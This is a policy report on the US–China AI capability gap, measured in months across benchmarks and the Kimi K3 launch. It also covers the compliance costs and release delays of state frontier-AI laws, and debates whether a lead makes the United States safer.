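DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish suggest an even shorter lag, because on those V4 looked about as good as two American models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is the most credible of the three because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it did not pick the ones that DeepSeek failed. But CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, even though DeepSeek's scores in its two worst fields, hacking and abstract reasoning, each rested on a single benchmark. CAISI also had to estimate the hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

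DeepSeek V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 on some of CAISI's benchmarks and far behind on others.

| Task | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in well-known software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting a program in another language | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 44% |
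| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking exercises | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |

CAISI had found the same pattern in November 2025, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93 percent to 92, but solved 40 percent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent.

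One reason is that the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Another is that small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one that does so 95 percent of the time would look almost equal on a quiz. But on jobs with 32 steps, where one mistake ruins the result, the first would finish about 72 percent and the second about 19 percent.

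In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a US model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking, so it trailed by about six months overall and four in hacking. It is unclear how much of the change from eight months to six was real progress, because the July results did not include abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest fields.

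### The 2.7 percent gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China "this year appears to be erasing the U.S. lead", citing Stanford's institute among its sources. The 2.7 percent figure has no clear meaning, so it doesn't show that the gap is small.

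It comes from ratings on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. The best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points. Ratings of this kind work as they do in chess, and the difference predicts how often the higher-rated side wins:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.556

People should therefore prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time, slightly more than the 50 percent expected if the two models were equally good.

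The 2.7 percent gap is the 39-point difference between the American model's Arena rating of 1,503 and the Chinese model's 1,464, divided by 1,464. The scale's starting point is arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the gap would become 8.4 percent. If it added 1,000 points, the gap would become 1.6 percent. In both cases voters would still prefer the American model 56 percent of the time. The percentage therefore cannot be converted into the number of months by which the Chinese model trails.

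The 39-point rating gap could be converted into months using the rate at which the top rating rises. At 10 points a month, the gap would be about four months, and at 20 points a month, about two. Even then, the estimate would reflect which answers people prefer, and most people do not ask a chatbot to break into a network or rewrite a large program.

### Kimi K3

After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, many people concluded that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see). Until then, American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot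 AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, and its headline put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

The short estimates come from comparing release dates. K3 ranked third on a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days and GPT-5.6 Sol for seven, so K3 seemed to be only weeks behind.

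In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that the Chinese model K3 trailed American models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. Both calculations used the same launch date for K3, so the whole difference came from the tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Chinese models do well, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index gives more credit for success on harder benchmarks, and K3 did worse on Epoch's advanced mathematics test than a seven-month-old American model.

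Epoch's figure was preliminary and had a wide margin of error. The 90 percent interval for K3's score ran from 153.9, close to Epoch's score for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), to 158.2, close to its score for GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The true lag could therefore have been anywhere from about three to seven months.

All these backward-looking figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3 is now. Congress may care more about how long China will take to match what American companies have today. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch's index and estimated that a Chinese model would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, around March 2027. That would be a lag of 11 months, roughly twice the backward-looking figure. A single strong Chinese model could overturn this forecast, but K3's preliminary score on the index was exactly on the trend set by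 earlier Chinese models, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3*.

A week after the launch, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of K3's hacking abilities, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers first gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. K3 built no attacks of this kind, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

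They then tested K3 on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, only a month older than K3, had reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best American models.

Fortune had called K3 a "Mythos-level model", but the test showed that it fell short of Mythos at hacking, the ability that made Mythos alarming. The test also showed that a Chinese model could take over a small, poorly defended network by itself, at least some of the time. The testers called their results preliminary. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, and the simulated network had no defenders. They did not convert the results into a lag in months, as AISI had for two earlier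 Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that those two performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 that lag had been six to ten months. It was somewhat longer on simulated networks than on short exercises, as one would expect if errors add up over a longer task.

### Unreleased models and practiced tests

Two biases probably make the American lead look shorter than it is, and Epoch warns about both.

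The first is that companies do not release everything they build. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, but the company announced the model on April 7 and did not release Fable 5, which scores about the same, until June 9. An analyst who goes by public releases would date that level of ability three and a half months after Anthropic's staff had it. The difference matters most to people who expect AI to take over AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. In an online discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant answered a claim that the gap was under two months excluding Mythos by saying that, for such a race, "the true number that matters is the best internally available model".

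Chinese companies also hold models back before release, and their public chatbots need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China. The gap between release dates therefore understates the American lead only if American companies wait longer to release their models. American companies probably did wait longer in the summer of 2026, when the US government restricted two of their launches, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much longer.

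The second bias is that developers can tune their models to public tests. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, it scored about 4 points below the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and about 18 points below it on PortBench, which is not. This difference doesn't prove that Z.ai tuned its model to the public test, because the two benchmarks involve different kinds of work and one may be harder. But Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. American companies also tune their models to public tests, so the size of the bias depends on how much more Chinese companies do it.

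### Is the gap closing?

The most dramatic evidence that the gap is closing comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, which compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a set of reasoning, coding and other tasks. The gap was 15 percent early in 2026 and about 9 percent in May, then 6 percent in July according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. It fell to 3 percent in October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, but only 3 of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

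These percentages are better than Stanford's, because a LiveBench score of zero means a model got nothing right. But scores cannot go above 100, so the gap tends to shrink as both countries' models approach the top. DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14 percent larger. The scores also don't measure how far behind DeepSeek is in time.

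Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting Chinese progress, and Zhang did not explain the basis for his estimate. At the end of November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

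Zhang described the present and Ahmed a possible future, so both could be right. The measurements are mixed. AISI's figures for hacking show the gap narrowing. The Decoder reports that on CAISI's chart of hacking ability, both countries' models have improved since early 2025, with China's always behind. scaling01 found no point where the Chinese trend would catch the American one on Epoch's index, but found that the two would cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap has probably narrowed on everyday tasks and the most popular tests, but the evidence for a lasting change in the gap is weak for broad ability on hard tasks.

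The gap may also differ by product. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that a single Chinese company may never overtake the American leaders on every measure, but that different companies could pass them in different fields, as ByteDance has arguably done with AI video. Three companies lead the field in the United States, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. If Gul is right, one Chinese company's bad year is unlikely to widen the gap much.

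The main estimates in months are these.

| Source | Basis | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Broad index, average over all days | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, four fields | About 6 |
| AISI, in Clark, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
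| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Zhang, in China Daily, October 2026 | Personal judgment | 2 to 3 |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Forecast | Up to 9 |

### What the Senate heard in 2025

On May 8, 2025, the day of the Commerce hearing, the security company Recorded Future estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that China was three to six months behind the United States. It thought China was unlikely to take a lasting lead by 2030.

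The estimates speakers gave at the hearing hold up fairly well. The lag on Epoch's index never fell below four months between 2023 and 2025, so Sen. Schmitt's minimum of two months was too low, but Sen. Lummis's six months was reasonable. Her claim that the lead was shrinking was less accurate, at least for that year, because the lag had grown to about eight months by December. Altman's "not a huge amount of time" was vague enough to fit every estimate made since. Kyle Chan, a China analyst, was similarly cautious in his written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, saying that China's best models lagged "by several months or more".

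The closeness premise is therefore true if it means that China is months, not years, behind. Most careful estimates put the gap in broad ability at four to eight months. Claims of a few weeks depend on tests that favor Chinese models, or on comparing K3 with American models that had only just come out. But a few months can make a large difference in ability. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four to eight months ahead can handle tasks two to four times as long.

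People on both sides of the regulation debate cite the American lead. Zuhair reports in *Chinese AI Models Trail U.S. by Just 3 to 6 Months* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, estimated China was three to six months behind and warned that overregulation could hand it the lead. Matt Sheehan argues that a modest testing rule would not decide the race, since China has made progress under heavy regulation. When K3 came out, Fortune wrote that it might lead Washington to loosen its controls on American companies, or encourage those who wanted tougher measures against Chinese ones. Supporters of testing can also point out that a lead of four to eight months would survive a 30-day review, even if it delayed American progress by the full 30 days.

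## How much US rules would slow American developers

A 30-day review shortens the American lead by 30 days only if the developer stops work while it waits, and most rules in this debate would not stop work. Some require employees to write a safety plan or file a report while the engineers carry on. Others delay the release of a finished model, which the company can use itself in the meantime. A few would delay training runs or the use of a company's newest model to build a better one.

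Rules that delay training directly shorten the US lead over China. Rules that delay a release reduce a company's revenue and what it learns from users, which may slow its next model somewhat. Paperwork slows development only if it takes people away from research. A law with million-dollar fines may therefore cause almost no delay, while a mild-sounding rule about how a company uses its own software may set it back by months.

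### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the oldest of three state laws on frontier models. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It must review the framework every year. With each new model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months or so, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the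 risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses.

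SB 53 does not require a developer to wait before releasing a model. The report it requires is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a company can publish both on the same day, and no official has to approve the report. The document that developers already issue with a new model (usually called a system card or model card) counts as the report if it contains the required information.

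One provision could indirectly delay a release. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it has promised to hold a model back until outside experts have tested it, the state can seek a penalty for an early release. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies may respond by making vaguer promises, which would avoid delays but weaken the law.

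California's SB 1047 would have required developers to meet testing and reporting requirements before they could train, use or release a covered model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York softened its law too. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. The amended version she signed in March 2026 dropped both provisions and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies its framework requirements from California's.

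The remaining differences are small for a company that already obeys SB 53. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they build or run a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of the model, so the requirement is closer to registration than licensing. The burden could still grow, since a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting requirements, according to Cooley.

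Illinois has brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers will need annual independent audits. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will have to spend staff time and pay an auditor, but the audits should rarely delay a launch because they aren't tied to the release schedule.

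Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written before the amendment, points out that New York's attorney general has no practical way to enforce the act against a Chinese company with no presence in the United States. Burgher Gray asks whether the act therefore puts an "asymmetric compliance burden" on domestic developers. It probably does, but this gives Chinese companies much of an advantage only if the burden is large, and the amendment removed the heaviest parts.

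The measures that could make developers wait are mostly federal: President Trump's voluntary 30-day tests, the evaluation before deployment that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, and Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait. Amodei's goes furthest because it applies to research. In late 2025, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was preparing a milder bill that would require developers to test their models and publish the results, but would not have a federal agency review the models directly.

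### What compliance costs

The most specific estimate of how much work a frontier AI law would create comes from a critic, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart used a June 2025 draft that still required audits, so the figures are probably too high for New York's present law but may be a better guide to Illinois's.

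If the highest figure, 2,810 hours, is right, compliance would take about one and a half people a year, at 2,000 working hours each. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate in Rinehart's related work on compliance costs, it would cost $1.1 million, or about 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Ten employees could finish the work in seven weeks while everyone else continued developing the next model.

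A count of hours omits two possible sources of delay. Some of the work needs the safety researchers who understand the models best, and they are scarce. Executives may also hesitate over a launch while lawyers argue about what counts as a "material" risk. But these effects would have to be many times larger than the estimate to delay a frontier model by even a month.

The cost estimates are shaky. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to each act as a company's compliance officer, then compared their answers with official figures for three other rules.

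| Rule | Who would have to comply | Official estimate, first-year hours per company | Language models' estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed federal reporting rule for advanced AI | At most 15 companies | 333 | 280 to 1,140 |
| California privacy rules: risk assessments | 13,000 to 52,000 businesses | 120 | 90 to 580 |
| California privacy rules: automated decisions | 13,000 to 52,000 businesses | 240 to 360 | 80 to 730 |

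Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate costs. The first-year figures support this only in part, since ChatGPT's lowest estimate was below the official one for all three rules. The models' estimates for later years were more consistent, with costs staying higher than officials expected. Nobody has checked any of these estimates against what a company spent, and Rinehart calls them "heroic".

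The official numbers are no more reliable. The figure of 333 hours per company comes from dividing a total of 5,000 hours among 15 companies. Divided among five, the same total would be 1,000 hours each. Three trade groups told the government that the total was far too low. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork. One understated the cost by as much as $270 million, and another overstated the time required by more than 12 million hours.

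California never estimated what SB 53 would cost developers. The Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft lists costs to the state, including about $2 million a year for eight positions in the state Department of Justice.

Industry statements conflict. Anthropic supported SB 53 and said the bill would formalize what it and other AI companies already did, while an analyst writing for the trade group Chamber of Progress predicted a "compliance minefield", as Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports. Anthropic's claim is plausible because, according to the act's findings, the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. But if the law mostly repeats existing practice, it adds little protection from the companies that were already careful, and its main value is to bind developers that publish too little or would drop their safeguards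 when a rival got ahead.

The frontier laws hardly affect small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to be covered. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post about an earlier draft of the California bill, puts the cost of a single training run at the computing threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. Only OpenAI and xAI had publicly crossed the threshold when the post was written, though more companies have probably done so since.

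The rules that reach small companies are the broad ones on privacy and automated decisions. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire outsiders to comply. At the market rates he quotes and the official number of hours, contracting out both of the California privacy duties in the table would cost a business about $160,000 in the first year. For a startup, that could be the cost of an engineer, so paperwork at that scale can slow a product down. An AEI analysis of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, used language models to estimate the cost at $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years.

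By comparison, if Rinehart's highest figures for RAISE held for a decade and a lawyer did all the work at the $100 an hour used in California's official study, a frontier developer would spend about $1.7 million over that decade. So a bill on the ordinary use of software could cost a modest company more than a frontier law costs OpenAI. Members of Congress who worry about compliance costs therefore have more reason to look at bills on ordinary software use. Frontier laws would cause very little delay in the race to build frontier models.

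### A thousand bills, a hundred laws

In September 2025, Thierer told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending and that "this danger is real". By November, 38 states had adopted more than 100 AI laws that year, according to a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished. The laws mainly concerned deepfakes, transparency and governments' own use of AI.

The article adds that, according to a recent study, 69 percent of those laws put no requirements on AI developers. That would leave a little over 30 laws that did, or about three for every hundred bills in the usual count. It is hard to judge how reliable the figure is, because the article does not name the study or say what the study counted as a requirement. A law that punishes someone for making a fake nude image clearly puts no requirement on the company that trained the model, but a law that makes employers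 check their hiring software for bias is harder to classify, since they will probably ask the developer for the evidence.

Laws that place no burden on developers can still burden the businesses that buy from them, and companies have to monitor pending bills, including those that never pass. But most of the 1,000 bills would not slow the training or release of a frontier model even if they became law.

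### Does regulation slow innovation?

Estimates of paperwork do not show whether regulation does wider harm by discouraging investors or making engineers cautious. Opponents of AI rules cite Europe as evidence that it does, as Ted Cruz did at the May 2025 Commerce hearing with his figures on growth and startup funding. Thierer testified that heavy rules had "devastated the European digital economy", citing two articles from *The Wall Street Journal*.

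The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so the act cannot have caused a gap that had been widening for three decades. Older European rules on privacy and employment might have caused it, but they are very different from a duty to publish a safety framework, so the gap is weak evidence about the effects of AI laws.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe has fallen behind in technology mainly for reasons other than digital regulation. National borders still divide its digital market, and its capital markets give young companies less money to grow. Its bankruptcy laws and business culture punish failure, and it has done less than the United States to attract talent from abroad. If she is right, Congress could adopt some European rules without causing American technology companies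 to fall behind as Europe's have.

Bradford shows that other causes could explain Cruz's figures, so regulation is not necessarily to blame. Regulation may still have done harm, but a comparison of two such different economies cannot show how much of the gap is due to any one cause.

Delayed launches, such as the late European releases that Sam Altman described at the Commerce hearing, are better evidence that rules slow companies down, because a company can say why it held a product back. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the same hearing that the race would depend on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". If he is right, a few months' absence from Europe is a real loss. But Chinese companies that sell there have to follow the same rules, so the delay does not obviously help them.

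The case that rules can help innovation rests largely on environmental law. Gilad Abiri, who calls the China argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", writes that environmental standards did not kill the car industry and that "they created Tesla and BYD". Abiri cites a 1995 paper by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued that a well-designed rule can lead companies to innovations that repay part or all of the cost of complying. Abiri also cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

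The review's findings on cost are reassuring, but they apply only partly to AI. Pollution rules encouraged innovation in reducing pollution. By analogy, AI safety rules would encourage better safety testing, which is valuable but different from developing the next model sooner. A carmaker can also absorb a delay of several months more easily than an AI developer whose lead over its rival is only that long. Government subsidies and cheaper batteries also explain much of Tesla's and BYD's success.

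Abiri also states that investment flows toward regulated markets, which is hard to reconcile with the startup figures that Cruz cited. Investors choose a market for many reasons, which weakens both claims.

SB 53 might eventually provide a better test, though there are too few frontier developers for it to reveal a small effect. The law's full duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so a researcher could compare how quickly developers just above and just below that line released new models before and after January 2026.

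### What a delay would do to the lead

Even if today's laws barely slow developers, Congress may consider rules that would slow them more. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that what matters is the gap between American and Chinese models "if we slowed down". Their essay, published on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2026, supports pacing AI development, and they want American companies to slow down together even if China agrees to nothing.

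Simple arithmetic helps here. Suppose American developers would reach a certain level of ability on some date and Chinese developers would reach it L months later. A US rule then delays the American arrival by d months. If Chinese developers learn from American models, their arrival slips as well, by a share k of the delay. The remaining lead is the time between the two new dates:

(L + kd) − d = L − d(1 − k)

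When k is 0, Chinese developers do not depend on American progress, and each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. When k is 1, they slow down as much as the Americans do, and the lead does not change. In the table below, L is seven months, the average on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025, and a month is 30 days.

| US delay | Lead left if k = 0 | Lead left if k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
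| One 30-day test | 6 months | 6.5 months |
| One 90-day wait | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| A 60-day wait for each of three model generations | 1 month | 4 months |
| A 90-day wait for each of three model generations | China ahead by 2 months | 2.5 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every day of waiting is a day of lost progress, that all the leading American companies wait and never make up the lost time, and that Chinese developers face no similar rule and keep their pace.

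On these assumptions, the United States would keep its lead after one test or one wait but could lose it after several. The China argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that applies to every new model than critics allow when they point out that 30 or 90 days is less than the lead. If the starting lead is four months, the low end of most careful estimates, three 90-day waits use it up even with k at 0.5. If it is seven months, the United States stays ahead after three such waits only if k is above about 0.22.

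But a rule's waiting time is usually longer than the delay it causes. During a 30-day test before release, the company can keep training its next model, so d may be close to zero. Under Amodei's wait, researchers could presumably keep working with older models. If the new model they had to set aside would have made research 1.5 times as fast, three months of work without it would have taken two months with it. Each wait would then delay them by one month, and three waits would delay them by three months, leaving a lead of four months even when k is 0.

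The more powerful the new model, the further a wait sets developers back. If the model would have made research ten times as fast, the same 90-day wait sets them back 2.7 months. People who expect AI to take over AI research should therefore assume that d is almost as long as the wait itself. The delay may also compound when each model builds the next.

Chinese developers might not keep their pace, either. They have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Chinese developers try to make up for this by using their chips more efficiently. That has kept them within months of the leaders, but closing the remaining gap and moving ahead may be harder, since there would be less American work to learn from. For that reason, the figure in the table that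 puts China two months ahead is probably the least reliable.

### How much of the delay would reach China

The share k depends largely on distillation. A developer sends many questions and tasks to a strong "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The student must already be capable, which requires training on huge amounts of text. A second stage, called post-training, then teaches it to write software or carry out long tasks. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that a stronger teacher makes part of post-training cheaper, because the student can learn from good solutions that its developer would otherwise have to find at great expense.

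Chinese developers clearly use the output of American models to train domestic rivals. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents and found that the methods are becoming more sophisticated (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). These documents show that the practice is common, but they don't show how much it improves the Chinese models.

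Nobody has a good estimate of k. The newsletter essay *America First* concludes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is "definitely borrowing something from US models", but that this does not explain all of K3's abilities, since Chinese teams are very talented and have developed techniques that American companies now use. The essay considers it very plausible that slowing American models would also slow open models elsewhere, which would put k above zero. The 0.5 in the table is only a convenient midpoint.

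tilmanr and Schaeffer offer a way to think about the number. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it gets from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, people returning from American jobs, and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models in their daily work.

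Only some of these would decline if American developers slowed down. A smuggled chip works just as well during an American pause, so it adds to China's ability without raising k. Distillation raises k, because a Chinese developer cannot copy a model that does not exist yet. American ideas that returning engineers already know would keep helping for a while, but then fewer new ones would arrive.

Distillation also changes the effect of delaying a release. Outsiders can normally query a model only after its developer releases it. If testing delays the release of a finished model by a month, American engineers can use it immediately, while Chinese developers must wait an extra month to start copying it. On the same assumptions as before, with L at seven months and k at 0.5, the American lead in models available internally would grow to 7.5 months. A testing period before release therefore doesn't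 necessarily help China, though the company would lose a month of sales and user feedback, which could cancel the gain.

American developers borrow from China as well. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital complains that a Western developer may lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model, while American companies prohibit the equivalent use of GPT or Claude. If repeated delays did put Chinese developers ahead, American developers could therefore learn from Chinese models and catch up faster, as long as China kept releasing its best models openly.

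tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation as the channel most worth attention, partly because they think it is fixable. Blocking it should slow Chinese developers whether or not American ones ever pause, so L would grow. But less of any American delay would then pass on to China, so k would fall. An American company that succeeded in protecting its models would have a longer lead to spend on safety work, and would spend it faster each time it waited.

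## Whether a faster pace makes the United States stronger or safer

A longer lead helps the United States only if the country can use the extra months well. The stakes premise is that leading brings lasting power, and the net benefit premise is that the extra speed is worth the lost protection. Both are harder to test than a claim about the gap between two models, because they mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet.

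### How a small lead could become decisive

The strongest argument for speed is the dominance doctrine, which holds that AI will take over AI research and the leader will pull further ahead. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's suggestion that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". His company, Anthropic, once told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later rounds. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing, but they write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of AI taking over AI research are arguably already visible in the engineering work of AI coding agents.

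A faster pace could widen the gap in ability between American and Chinese systems even if the lead in months did not grow. Suppose that both countries' systems improve themselves in the same way and that China stays six months behind, however fast the pace. If the length of tasks the systems can handle doubles about every four months, as it does now, the American systems can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the Chinese systems can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would let them handle tasks 64 times as long.

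So the leader would have an enormous advantage for half a year, and would then lose it unless it had used the time to pull further ahead or to stop its rival. American companies might be able to pull further ahead because they have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Stopping the rival could mean threatening or attacking its AI program. Amadori and colleagues find this possibility in the writings of people who expect AI to bring dominance.

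Leopold Aschenbrenner would prefer to bargain with China. Once it was clear that the United States would win the AI race, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of the technology and common safety rules. Aschenbrenner also argues that a healthy lead gives the leader "room to maneuver", because it can "cash in" some months of that lead to make its own systems safe.

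One experiment offers mild support for this idea. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but built up a risk of a setback. The paper predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no significant difference. A later search for other patterns found that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and tended to be more careful when they were ahead. A short game between volunteers is weak evidence of how two governments would behave, and the pattern also suggests that the country behind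 would become more reckless.

The argument that a lead gives the United States time for safety work is awkward for opponents of safety rules. That time helps only if someone uses it for safety, and a compulsory test or waiting period is one way to do that. Amodei's views are consistent on this point, since he wanted a durable lead and now proposes to use 60 to 90 days of it at a time. A senator who rejects every rule because it would shorten the lead cannot also count future safety work among the lead's benefits.

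Rendall and colleagues doubt that the bargain would work. Beijing might attack before the United States got far enough ahead to dictate terms, and an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. They also doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about safety to use a lead to make AI safer. That objection weakened somewhat on September 29, 2026, when six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

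### What leaks and what breaks

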